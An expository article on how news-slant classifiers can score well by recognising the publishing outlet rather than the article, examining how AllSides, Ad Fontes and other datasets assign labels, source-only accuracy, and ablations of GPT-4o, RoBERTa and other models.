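# Outlet identity as a shortcut in media-slant classification

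## Media-slant classification and what counts as a shortcut

Media-slant classification is the task of assigning a political leaning to a news item, usually an article or the title and description of a video. The label is left, centre or right, which some researchers call liberal, neutral or conservative. The outlet is the newspaper, website, broadcaster or video channel that published the item. Outlets have slants too, and many American readers could identify the slant of Fox News or MSNBC without opening an article. But an item's slant can differ from its outlet's, because a conservative newspaper also runs plain reports of court rulings and the occasional column by a liberal.

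Many of the datasets behind media-slant classifiers take an article's slant label from its outlet, so a program can score well by recognising the publisher and ignoring the article. Anyone relying on that program's output would mistake what is mostly a measure of the publisher for a measure of the news content.

### Who uses the labels

Rating articles by hand is too slow for the number that platforms carry. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) listed several uses for an automatic method: newsrooms could check their own output, aggregators could show a story from several political sides, and systems that rate whole outlets could point to the articles behind a rating.

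Academics mostly want the labels for audits. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, built a classifier for news articles and YouTube videos because testing whether a recommendation system pushes people towards partisan material requires a leaning for each item it recommends. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the language model GPT-5.2 to place 13,777 articles, and three AI browsers' summaries of them, on a left–right scale. The articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning US outlets, so copying each outlet's label to its articles would have marked about two-thirds of them as left- or right-leaning. GPT-5.2 instead rated 8,381 of the articles, or 61%, as neutral. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, its labels agreed with human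 ones 80% of the time.

Some audits classify content by its source. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, sorts 1,000 web domains by type of medium. These are only 1.8% of the domains in the data but account for 89.6% of all recommendations, so labeling a small share of domains covers most of the recommendations. Among YouTube creators, the study assigns a political orientation only to politicians with a known party. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) applies a left/neutral/right classifier to language models' training text and checks the result against a count of documents from left- and right-leaning outlets.

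### Inputs and classifiers

A classifier may receive an item's title, its description or full body, its URL, and a separate source field naming the outlet. Researchers differ in which of these inputs they supply. The choice matters because a URL normally contains the outlet's domain, so a classifier given the URL also receives the outlet's name, even if researchers unintentionally supply it this way after leaving out the source field.

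There are two broad kinds of classifier. The first, a trained classifier, learns from labelled examples by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Early methods used word counts; *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) traces one line of work back to Gentzkow and Shapiro, who in 2006 compared the language of the media with that of political speeches. By 2020 researchers were using BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text to learn general patterns of English, and a close variant, RoBERTa. The network turns an article into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts these into a probability for each label. Baly and colleagues' version had 110 million adjustable parameters and took in 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of the text the network should use, so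 training reinforces the use of any phrase that helps predict the label, even one that has nothing to do with politics.

The other kind is a prompted language model, which is given an instruction instead of being trained for the task. Haroon and colleagues' prompt begins: "Classify the following news article titles as ideologically liberal, neutral, or conservative". A second version adds that the news source is provided for context. The method is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no examples and few-shot when it contains a few labelled ones. Haroon and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on YouTube titles from 64% to 69% by adding twelve examples that were balanced across the labels and covered the same subject matter as the title being classified.

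Both kinds are still used, often on old data. The collection that Baly and colleagues released in 2020 comes from AllSides, a US website that rates political leanings and shows coverage from different sides next to each other. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) still drew on it to test nine language models.

### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy is the share of items whose predicted label matches the reference label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of three F1 scores, one per label, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each label, precision is the share of items predicted to have that label whose reference label matches, and recall is the share of items with that reference label that are predicted correctly. The majority baseline is the score of a rule that gives every item the most common label in the test set.

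Baly and colleagues' test set shows why people report both measures. The most common label there covers 41.67% of the articles, so the majority rule has an accuracy of 41.67%. For that label its recall is 1 and its precision 0.4167, which gives

F1 = (2 × 0.4167 × 1) / (0.4167 + 1) = 0.588.

For the other two labels F1 is zero. The average is 0.196, a much more honest description of a rule that ignores its input.

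Kennedy and colleagues found that the task can be hard from text alone. They gave nine models the title and body of 12,000 articles from the AllSides collection, with equal numbers for each label, so that guessing would get a third of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an accuracy of 48.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.462, and GPT-5 reached 47.5% accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 had an accuracy of 37.3% but a macro-F1 of only 0.289. The commercial models all leaned towards answering "centre". Newer models have since replaced these and may well score differently. The models may have misjudged the articles, or the labels may partly reflect something that a reader of the article cannot see. Kennedy and colleagues treat the labels as a practical reference, not as ground truth.

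### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the task is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three features would separate them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. All three also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so those pictures can't show which one the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

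A good test score is therefore weak evidence of which rule a classifier has learned when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They usually do, because the standard practice is to split one collection at random, so any accidental link between the feature and the label appears in both parts. Collecting more data of the same sort does not fix this, since large datasets have systematic biases of their own. The solution is to test the classifier on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

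Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case that closely resembles the news problem. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, it could make reasonably good predictions from the hospital's usual rate while using very little medical evidence. Similarly, if an outlet has a recognisable house style and a settled leaning, a slant classifier can identify the outlet and predict its usual slant.

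Whether outlet identity is a shortcut depends on the question being asked. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone wants to know which newspapers lean left, they are asking about the newspapers themselves, so using their names is hardly a shortcut. Even with a single article, a person who knows the publisher may reasonably use that knowledge to interpret an ambiguous headline. Relying on the outlet becomes a problem when users take a classifier's label as a description of an item's content and the classifier has not used that content.

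### An invented example

Suppose the left-leaning Beacon, the centrist Ledger and the right-leaning Sentinel each contribute 100 articles. Careful readers who do not know the publisher label each article, and 291 of their labels match the outlet's. The other nine articles, three from each outlet, are conflict cases, meaning that their article-level label differs from their outlet's label. They make up 3% of the total, close to what Baly and colleagues found in the AllSides collection, where 1,080 of 34,737 articles (3.11%) had a different label from their source.

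One classifier could work from an article's text and make some mistakes. Another could be a three-row table that returns the outlet's usual leaning without using the text.

| Classifier | Ordinary articles (291) | Conflict cases (9) | All articles (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 282 correct (96.9%) | 8 correct (88.9%) | 290 correct (96.7%) |
| Outlet lookup | 291 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 291 correct (97.0%) |

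The lookup table wins on overall accuracy by one article. Macro-F1 would not expose the table's weakness either, because the table also scores 0.97 on that metric if the conflict cases fall evenly across the labels. The two classifiers differ clearly only on the nine conflict cases. The table gets all nine wrong because a conflict case is defined as one where the outlet's usual leaning is the wrong answer. A random test set of 1,200 articles with the AllSides rate of conflict would contain about 37 such cases, which an average could easily hide.

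The result is worse if the dataset's makers copy each outlet's label to all 100 of its articles instead of reading them. The labels then no longer identify the nine conflict cases, and the lookup table scores 300 out of 300. The text classifier loses credit for the eight conflict cases it classified correctly. If it gave the outlet's own leaning for the ninth, it gains credit for that one, and its accuracy falls overall to 283 out of 300, or 94.3%. A researcher choosing between the two on this test would pick the table.

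### How the outlet gets in

Real classifiers rarely rely on the outlet alone, but it can influence their answers in three ways, and an experiment that blocks one may not block the others.

The most obvious shortcut is the outlet's name in the input, where it can appear in the source field, the URL or a visible masthead. In one of Haroon and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o labelled the video title "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" as neutral, but changed the label to liberal when it was also given the channel's name, CNN. A researcher can prevent this by leaving the name out.

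Cues in the text are harder to remove. A newsletter notice at the foot of an article may identify the outlet as surely as its name does, and house style may also identify it, though less obviously. Baly and colleagues removed the names of authors and outlets from their articles but still expected that a classifier might learn each outlet's style and associate it with a political leaning. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, examined existing models trained only on political bias and found that all of them tended to predict the source too.

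Prior knowledge of an outlet can also provide the shortcut. A trained classifier can learn from its labelled examples that Beacon articles are usually left. A language model may have learned as much about a real newspaper before it sees any examples, because its training data include so much writing about the media. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* uses this knowledge openly, asking models questions about an outlet and combining the answers into a rating. In article-level work, the same knowledge is a problem. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, withheld the outlet's name from GPT models for this reason. When they tried a prompt that listed outlets by their usual leaning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the AllSides collection rose from 62% to 68%, but they suspected that the model might be picking up keywords instead of analysing the article.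 If so, the model combined two routes, using a cue in the text to identify the outlet and the list to find its slant.

There is good evidence that models' learned associations with outlets affect their judgements, although some of it concerns trust rather than slant. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve language models pairs of stories with the same content under different outlet names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and instructions to disregard the source made little difference. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, changed only the masthead on screenshots of news articles and found that this greatly changed a vision-language model's credibility judgements. The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to that of professional raters, and Liao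 and Cao consider most of its preference warranted.

Haroon and colleagues suggest that language models have prior knowledge of large news organisations but not of smaller YouTube channels, so a smaller channel's name is less informative to them. Prior knowledge also complicates testing. Keeping an outlet out of the training data stops a BERT classifier from learning that outlet's leaning from the labels, but this is much less effective for a model like GPT-4o, which may already have encountered the outlet's name and reputation.

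## How slant labels are made and how they come to follow the outlet

How much a classifier gains by recognising the outlet depends on how people made the labels. If they copied each outlet's rating to all its articles, the outlet's name predicts every label. If they judged each article separately, the name predicts the labels only to the extent that the outlet's articles share a slant or the raters' opinion of the outlet influenced their judgements.

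### Copying an outlet's rating to its articles

The easiest method is distant supervision, which means labelling examples by a rule instead of examining each one. Here the rule is that an article shares its outlet's leaning. Baly and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect articles from the feeds of websites with known leanings, take each site's rating from a body such as AllSides, NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check, and give that rating to every article collected from the site. The rule can label any number of articles, whereas rating by hand takes time and expertise.

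Outlet ratings can come from different kinds of sources. Aksenov, Bourgonje and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained Classification of Political Bias in German News*, had no article-level labels for German media, so they used a survey in which 1,065 people had placed 40 German outlets on a seven-point scale. They divided the average ratings into five classes, from far-left to far-right, and labeled 47,362 articles from 34 publishers with their publisher's class. For the Dutch dataset *DpgMedia2019* (2019), researchers computed a partisanship score for each newspaper from its readers' political leanings, then decided to treat de Volkskrant, Trouw and Het Parool as partisan and the rest as non-partisan. This decision determined the publisher-level labels of 103,812 articles.

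In both datasets, the outlet is the whole label.

Researchers are still compiling outlet ratings. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 2,600 outlets with political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlet ratings suit this benchmark because its purpose is to profile outlets. Such ratings become a problem when someone labels each article with its outlet's rating.

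### What AllSides rates

AllSides gives an outlet or writer one of five ratings (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right) and a number from −6 to +6. It combines several methods, which differ in whether the raters know whose work they are judging.

In an AllSides editorial review, a politically balanced panel of six to nine people examines an outlet's homepage, politics section, photos and recent articles, so the panelists almost certainly know its name. AllSides has them judge only the content, not who owns or reads the outlet. In a blind survey, ordinary Americans rate a small sample of headlines and articles, without pictures, after AllSides has removed all branding and identifying information. Visitors to the website can also vote on a rating, and they see the outlet's name and current rating when they do. These votes do not set the rating, but many disagreements may prompt AllSides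 to review it.

These methods overlap. AllSides' *Updating Our Media Bias Ratings* describes a blind version of the editorial review, in which participants read three full articles from each of five disputed outlets without attribution. In the newer Editorial Review Survey (AllSides, 2026), six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven full articles from one outlet. They see the articles in their original format, which would normally include the masthead.

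The Bulwark was the first outlet to go through the new method, in December 2025. AllSides moved it from Lean Right to Left, although the reviewers noted that the bias varied by article. A researcher using AllSides ratings to label articles would have marked every Bulwark article as right-leaning in November 2025 and the same articles as left-leaning in January 2026.

Blinding the raters is worthwhile because it keeps an outlet's reputation out of its rating, but it doesn't stop labels from following the outlet. When someone copies that rating to an article no rater has read, the label is not based on the article's content, however carefully AllSides arrived at the rating.

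### Labels for single items

Ad Fontes Media, the US company behind the Media Bias Chart, works in the other direction, scoring articles and building an outlet's score from them. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, at least three analysts rate each article, one each from the left, centre and right. They score it alone, then compare scores and discuss any discrepancies, and the company averages the results. Otero, Von Wald and colleagues, in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, give the scale as −42 (left) to +42 (right) and say that analysts assess bias by considering the political positions an article advocates, its language, and its choice or omission of topics. Haroon and colleagues used these scores to label everything below −14 liberal and everything above +14 conservative.

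The label therefore applies to the article, but the procedure on Ad Fontes's *Methodology* page includes no step for hiding the outlet's name, and the analysts look at headlines and pictures as well as text. Ad Fontes also has each analyst rate articles from as many outlets as possible, to make them more familiar with sources across the spectrum. It often takes several articles from a site on the same day so that analysts can judge what the outlet chose to cover. This is a sensible way to detect bias by omission, but it lets knowledge of the outlet influence an article's score. The published procedure doesn't show how large that influence is. Measuring it requires data, for example from testing how well a language model predicts the labels from the outlet's name alone.

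Haroon and colleagues labeled YouTube videos without using raters. They estimated the politics of Twitter users from the left- and right-leaning politicians and news media those users follow, then estimated each video's slant from the users who shared it. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). Haroon and colleagues called videos at or below −0.33 liberal, those at or above +0.33 conservative, and the rest neutral. Their set of 49,894 political videos, collected in 2021 and 2022, covers more than 8,523 channels.

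They acknowledge that this approach ignores a video's content. But the channel can affect the score in two ways. People can see whose video they are sharing, and may share it partly for that reason. And since the news media that people follow help to determine their estimated politics, a Fox News video could get a conservative score because followers of Fox News shared it. This doesn't make the label wrong, since audiences often know the slant of what they are sharing. But a routine report on a hurricane may be labeled liberal or conservative because of the politics of the channel's fans.

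| Label | What people judge | Do they see the outlet's name? | How the outlet enters an item's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ratings copied by Aksenov and colleagues | Whole outlets | Yes | It is the whole label |
| AllSides editorial review, copied to articles | Whole outlets | Usually | It is the whole label |
| AllSides blind survey, copied to articles | A sample of an outlet's content | No | It is the whole label |
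| Ad Fontes panels | Single articles and episodes | No blinding step described | Through what analysts know of the outlet, and its real consistency |
| Twitter sharing | Nothing directly; users choose what to share | Yes | Through who shares the video and which media they follow |

### Source-only accuracy

A single number can express how closely the labels in a dataset follow the outlet. The source-only accuracy is the best score available to a rule that receives the outlet's name and nothing else. For each outlet, the best such rule answers with the label most common among that outlet's articles. Its accuracy is

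A = Σₛ P(s) × max P(y | s),

where P(s) is the share of the dataset's articles that come from outlet s, P(y | s) is the share of that outlet's articles with label y, the maximum runs over the labels, and the sum runs over the outlets. In practice this is just counting: find the most common label for each outlet, add up the articles that have it, and divide by the total.

For Baly and colleagues' AllSides collection, which covers 73 outlets, there is a shortcut: copying the outlet's label fails only on the 1,080 articles whose label differs from it. Copying is therefore right for

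(34,737 − 1,080) / 34,737 = 33,657 / 34,737 = 96.9%

of the articles. The true value of A can't be lower than this and may be slightly higher, because if an outlet's rating is not the most common label among its own articles, the best rule would use the more common label. For comparison, the majority baseline for the whole collection is about 37%.

The formula is less reliable when outlets have few items. An outlet with a single article always scores 100%, because its most common label is its only one. The YouTube set averages fewer than six videos per channel, so applying the formula to the whole set would make channels look more predictive than they are. A fairer test takes each channel's most common label from the training data and checks how often it matches the labels of separate items. The result also depends on the mix of outlets. Baly and colleagues' test set has 100 articles from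 each of 12 outlets, so each outlet counts equally regardless of how many articles it has in the full collection.

### The disputed labels in the AllSides collection

Researchers disagree about whether the labels were made for individual articles or taken from their outlets, and the meaning of the 96.9% depends on which is true. Baly and colleagues write that AllSides stands out because it provides "annotations of political ideology for individual articles", and that these come from blind surveys, editorial reviews, independent reviews, third-party analysis and community feedback. Chun and colleagues say that each article has the AllSides rating of the outlet that published it, with the five points of the scale reduced to three. The 96.9% shows that articles nearly always share their outlet's leaning if Baly and colleagues are right, but it is mostly a result of copying outlet ratings onto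 articles if Chun and colleagues are right.

AllSides' own accounts of its work support Chun and colleagues on the main point. AllSides uses the methods that Baly and colleagues list to rate outlets and writers, but it places articles in its side-by-side display differently. According to the April 2023 version of its guide, its editors choose a subject and then look through their outlet ratings for three sources that have covered it, typically from three different points on the spectrum. AllSides also counted articles by their outlet's rating when it checked its own balance for the first half of 2025, and found that 30% came from outlets rated Center.

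These pages are newer than the 2020 collection, so AllSides could have worked differently when Baly and colleagues downloaded the articles. An older AllSides post, *How Did We Get That Bias Rating?* (2013), makes that unlikely. It describes the problem of interesting articles from sources whose bias AllSides knew little about. AllSides' solution was to show how confident it was in the rating. If it had been rating each article on its content, knowing little about the source would have mattered much less.

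The labels of 1,080 articles differ from those of their publishing sources, although Chun and colleagues write that the two are the same. The most likely explanation is that AllSides rates a number of commentators individually and often rates a newspaper's opinion pages separately if they differ significantly from its news section. A conservative columnist could then have a "right" label while the left-leaning paper that runs the column has a "left" one. A separate opinion rating would create an exception only if it fell in a different category of the three-way scale, where Lean Left and Left both become "left". Some exceptions could also come from ratings that changed between downloads. These explanations are inferences from how AllSides works, and they could be checked against the bylines and sections of the 1,080 articles.

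On this reading, the 3.11% measures how often AllSides had something other than the outlet's main rating to attach to an article, not how often articles depart from their outlet's leaning. Labels that mostly come from outlet ratings can't test the assumption behind distant supervision, though Baly and colleagues took the figure as a sign that it generally holds. Even if someone had read each article, the choice of articles would weaken the test, because AllSides tries not to represent a whole side of the media with a single outlier.

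Aksenov and colleagues repeat the original description, that AllSides annotates individual articles, and Haroon and colleagues describe the collection as expert annotations of news articles. Readers of these papers would reasonably expect the labels to be based on each article's content. Labels copied from the outlet may also help explain the low scores in Kennedy and colleagues' test, since a model loses a point when it correctly labels a fair report in a left-leaning newspaper as centrist.

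### How often articles depart from their outlet

Researchers need labels from people who have read the articles to measure how closely articles follow their outlet's leaning. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) collected such labels in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* and used them to check three assumptions: that labellers' own politics don't affect their labels, that articles follow their outlet's leaning, and that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics. They warn that all three could be invalid even for a small dataset.

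Because the first assumption fails, the second is harder to test. If labellers' politics affect their answers, some of the apparent differences between articles and outlets come from the labellers. That doesn't justify copying outlets' labels onto their articles, since the people who rate outlets have politics too.

The third assumption matters because a single rating has to cover everything an outlet publishes. *Mining the online infosphere* (2021), a survey of research on online media, cites evidence that ABC News and CNN showed a heavy liberal bias on guns but a conservative one on immigration. If so, a copied rating would be systematically wrong for whole topics, and a classifier could learn the error as if it were a fact about the topic.

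The BASIL corpus, which Fan and colleagues published in 2019, gives actual numbers for three outlets. It contains 100 sets of three articles, each set covering one event as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. A human annotator judged the leaning of each article. van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, counted the results:

| Outlet | Right | Centre | Left |
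|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| New York Times | 15 | 54 | 31 |
| Huffington Post | 10 | 52 | 38 |
| All | 75 | 144 | 81 |

The outlets differ in the expected direction, but none of them has more than 54 articles with the same label. The best source-only rule labels every Fox News article "right" and every article from the other two outlets "centre", and its accuracy is (50 + 54 + 52) / 300 = 52%. Labelling every article "centre" gets 48%, so knowing the outlet raises accuracy by four percentage points.

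Labelling articles by their outlet's reputation is less accurate than ignoring the outlet. Van den Berg and Markert cite earlier work that places Fox News strongly to the right, the New York Times slightly to the left and the Huffington Post strongly to the left. Giving every article its outlet's label would be correct for 50 + 31 + 38 = 119 articles, or 40%.

The finding that 60% of copied labels are wrong may not hold for other datasets. BASIL has only three outlets and 300 articles, and all three outlets covered the same events, which removes any slant that comes from choosing different stories. Definitions of "centre" also differ. Baly and colleagues use it to mean a centrist political ideology, not a lack of political bias. Otero and colleagues allow an article into the middle of their scale if it takes a centrist position, balances opposing ones, or reports facts with little characterisation.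 The third criterion would make much ordinary reporting by partisan outlets count as centrist, which would lower agreement with outlet ratings. Still, the gap between 52% and 96.9% is too wide to attribute to definitions without evidence, and BASIL is the dataset in which someone judged each article's leaning.

### SemEval-2019 Task 4

SemEval-2019 Task 4, an early competition, showed the practical drawbacks of copying publishers' labels to their articles. Teams had to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles with an extreme left or right slant. The organisers, Kiesel and colleagues, supplied 754,000 articles labelled by publisher, using lists from BuzzFeed News and Media Bias/Fact Check, and another 1,273 labelled by hand according to content. Part of the hand-labelled set was used to test the entries. According to Aksenov and colleagues, 42 teams submitted valid entries.

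Baly and colleagues report that all the top systems performed best when trained only on the hand-labelled articles, even though articles with copied labels outnumbered them by almost 600 to one.

The systems were from 2019 and were small by current standards. The comparison also favoured the hand-labelled articles, since the test used labels of the same kind, but that is the relevant comparison for anyone who wants to know about articles. If the copied labels had differed from the hand-made ones only by random errors, having so many of them should have helped, because random errors tend to cancel out. A more plausible explanation is that the errors were systematic. Even with more data, a model that learns which publishers are hyperpartisan is learning a different task from judging individual articles.

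### Other metadata that identifies the outlet

In a 2018 project on article-level slant, Kulkarni and colleagues copied AllSides outlet ratings to articles and gave their classifier URL contents along with the text. Aksenov and colleagues credit the project with showing that an article's title and link structure matter. But when the label is the outlet's rating, an article's own address and its links to earlier stories on the same site could help the classifier simply because they name the outlet. Baly and colleagues add that the same outlets appeared in the training and test sets, so learning to recognize outlets would improve a model's test score.

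Bylines have a similar effect, because a staff reporter's name appears mostly in one publication, and Baly and colleagues removed them. Section names are easier to overlook. Aksenov and colleagues received some of their German articles from a service that had already stripped out advertisements and page code, and they then searched the whole collection for leftover imprints, advertisements and subscription requests. Their first models still quickly learned to recognise publishers from section names, style and other remnants, so the team kept the publishers in the test set out of the training set.

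The way researchers collect articles can leave traces in the text. After cleaning, Aksenov and colleagues had 26,235 articles from 34 publishers through the news service and 21,127 from 15 publishers through their own crawler, a program that downloads pages and extracts the text. The two collections overlapped in time but shared no exact duplicates, which the researchers attributed to differences between the crawlers. The same article probably came out slightly differently depending on the program. If one program collected most of a publisher's articles, a classifier could use that program's quirks to narrow down the publisher, even though they have nothing to do with the publisher's writing.

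An article's date can also become linked to its label. Aksenov and colleagues discarded everything from before 2018 because they had few older articles. If all their reports of some event came from outlets with the same label, a model could learn to associate the event with that label. Baly and colleagues had a similar concern about topics, and they liked the AllSides collection because it covers each topic from several sides.

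### Blinded annotation and its cost

The obvious remedy is to have people rate individual articles without knowing who published them. AllSides already removes the branding in its blind surveys, and Ad Fontes already rates individual articles. Combining the two methods would stop an outlet's reputation from directly influencing the label, and conflict cases would appear in the data as often as they really occur. Source-only accuracy would then measure how consistent outlets are, which can't be learned from copied labels.

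Blinding may fail if attentive readers recognise a newspaper from its house style, so annotators should also guess the outlet to show how well the blinding worked. Blinding also doesn't remove the influence of the annotators' own politics, the problem that Ganguly and colleagues found. And a reader who doesn't know the outlet, or what else it published that day, will struggle to judge bias by omission. Someone who considers omission part of an article's slant might therefore prefer the Ad Fontes method, and accept that knowledge of the outlet somewhat affects the score.

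The larger obstacle is labour. Ad Fontes began rating with teams of analysts in 2019 and employs more than 30 of them, each with 35 hours of initial training and another 40 hours a year. Otero and colleagues counted 82,300 rated articles and episodes in December 2024, and by 2026 the company had passed 94,600. SemEval's organisers got eight times as many labels as that by using lists of publishers. Having three people read each article in Baly and colleagues' collection would require 104,211 readings. If each reading took ten minutes, the work would take about 17,400 hours, or more than nine years for one person working full-time.

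A test set takes much less time to label. Three readings of 1,200 articles would take 600 hours on the same assumption. Baly and colleagues consider distant supervision acceptable for training and object mainly to using it for testing, so a project with little money could copy labels for its training data and pay for blinded ones in the test. Judging by SemEval, a model trained on copied labels may learn the wrong thing, but the test would reveal it.

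Even perfect labels leave the outlet useful to a classifier, because outlets do lean. Removing that advantage requires choosing articles so that each outlet has equal numbers of each label, which lowers source-only accuracy to a third. This can't be done with labels copied from the outlet, since each outlet then has only one label. Article-level labels allow it, but many articles have to be discarded. In BASIL, the rarest label limits Fox News to 36 articles (12 of each label), the New York Times to 45 and the Huffington Post to 30, so only 111 of the 300 articles would remain.

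A 2006 collection avoided the problem by taking all its articles from one website, so the outlet's name can't predict an article's side. According to Baly and colleagues, Lin and colleagues gathered 594 articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict from bitterlemons.org, written by two editors and about 200 guests. With so many guests, a classifier has less to gain from learning individual writing styles. Baly and colleagues judged the collection too small to train modern deep-learning models.

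## Accuracy with the source, the title and the body given separately

A rule that copies each outlet's label is right for 96.9% of the AllSides collection, but that figure doesn't show how much a classifier gains from the outlet's name. Researchers measure this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or isolates an input and measures how accuracy changes. Haroon and colleagues ran one on all seven combinations of three inputs (the title, the source field and a description).

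The ablation used three datasets: AllSides, whose labels mostly follow the outlet's rating; Ad Fontes items, which a panel scored; and YouTube videos labeled according to who shared them. The classifiers were three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Mistral) and two trained ones: RoBERTa and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a much simpler neural network. Newer models have replaced all three language models, and no one appears to have published the same ablation on a 2026 model.

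### What the description contains

The description of a YouTube video is the text the uploader puts below it, but for a news article the word could mean a summary, the opening lines or the whole body. The whole body was available for AllSides, since the README listed on Google Dataset Search describes a field with each article's original text.

The language models can't always have received the full body, though. Llama 2 takes in at most 4,096 tokens, and Haroon and colleagues ran it on titles and descriptions with twelve worked examples in the prompt. If the examples also had descriptions, that leaves about 315 tokens, or roughly 240 words, for each example and for the article being classified. Most news articles are longer, so the description was either a short extract or a body that the researchers or the software cut off.

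The ablation doesn't measure how well GPT-4o judges a full article. The best available comparison is Kennedy and colleagues' test on articles from the same collection, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the title and body and reached only 48% accuracy. More text might not have helped GPT-4o much either.

### GPT-4o's accuracy with each input

These are GPT-4o's scores with no examples in the prompt:

| Input | AllSides | Ad Fontes | YouTube |
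|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Source | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Description | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Title and source | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Title and description | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Source and description | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

On AllSides, GPT-4o was most accurate when given only the outlet's name. The same was true of the other two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which scored 82% and 83% from the name alone and no higher than 46% without it.

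Adding the title to the outlet's name lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88% to 74%. The way the articles were labeled explains much of the drop. If an article's label is just its outlet's rating, the title adds nothing useful for a model that already links the outlet to the right rating, and a neutral-sounding title can easily mislead the model.

The prompt probably made this worse by including the instruction "Titles with no ideological content are classified as neutral". GPT-4o lost accuracy whenever it followed that instruction on a bland headline from a partisan outlet. This would also explain why the score fell much further with the title than with the description, where it fell only to 85%. Rerunning the test without the instruction would show how much of the drop it caused.

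On Ad Fontes, accuracy was 86% with the text and outlet name together and 80% with the name alone. The text helps because an article's label can differ from the one its outlet usually gets. For example, *ad fontes content full*, a table of scores and article texts on Hugging Face, includes a Breitbart item in which the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar calls Donald Trump a racist. Its bias score is 3.67, well inside the neutral band. A model given only the name "Breitbart" would very likely misclassify the item as conservative.

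The outlet's name predicted Ad Fontes labels more accurately than the title and description combined, which scored 75%. An ablation can't show how much of this comes from the analysts knowing the outlet and how much from the outlet's slant being consistent, because both make the name predict the label.

On YouTube, classification from the channel's name was no more accurate than from the title, and adding the name to the title did not change accuracy. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's lack of information about small channels. The labels may also contribute, because they depend on who shared each video and so can vary more within a channel than AllSides labels do within a newspaper.

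Some of the YouTube labels may be wrong. A domain expert labelled 561 of the videos, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert 79% of the time. It agreed with the audience-based labels at most 74% of the time, whatever inputs and examples it was given. This suggests some of its "errors" were reasonable readings of the video. But if the expert could see the channel names, GPT-4o and the expert may have agreed partly because both relied on those names.

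### The trained baselines

On AllSides, the MLP, like GPT-4o, was less accurate with the title and source together (57%) than with the source alone (69%). It scored 43% with the title alone. An MLP has no prompt, so the instruction about neutral titles can't be the whole reason that adding text lowers accuracy. A trained network can also learn patterns from its training headlines that don't hold for the test articles, and those would interfere with what it had learned about outlet names.

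On AllSides, RoBERTa's results followed a different pattern, with an accuracy of 52% from the title, 48% from the source and 58% from both. GPT-4o was slightly less accurate from the title alone, at 50%, but reached 74% when it also had the source. Its advantage on this dataset therefore came from what it had already learned about news outlets, and there is no sign that it was better at judging the headlines. On Ad Fontes, GPT-4o was more accurate from the title alone, at 69% against RoBERTa's 35%.

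Classifiers have to be compared on the same inputs. Haroon and colleagues used each baseline's best-scoring combination of source, title and body in their main comparison. For the MLP on AllSides, that was the source with no text, so this baseline classifies articles by outlet name alone.

### Which AllSides split the test used

Baly and colleagues released the AllSides data with two splits. The random split has the same outlets in the training and test sets, while the media-based split has no outlet in both. What the baselines could have learned depends on which split Haroon and colleagues used.

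They trained on 26,590 articles and tested on 1,300. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) uses what appears to be the same release and reports 37,554 articles from 389 web domains, so 9,664 articles, about a quarter, were in neither set. Some of these would form a validation set, which researchers use to tune a model before testing it. Leaving out more than that makes more sense for a media-based split than for a random one, because once an outlet is in the test set, its remaining articles can't go into training.

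The baselines' scores are stronger evidence. If the test outlets had also been in the training data, a network could have learned each outlet's label from its name and scored close to 97%, but the MLP scored 69% and RoBERTa 48%. Haroon and colleagues almost certainly used the media-based split, although this is an inference from the numbers.

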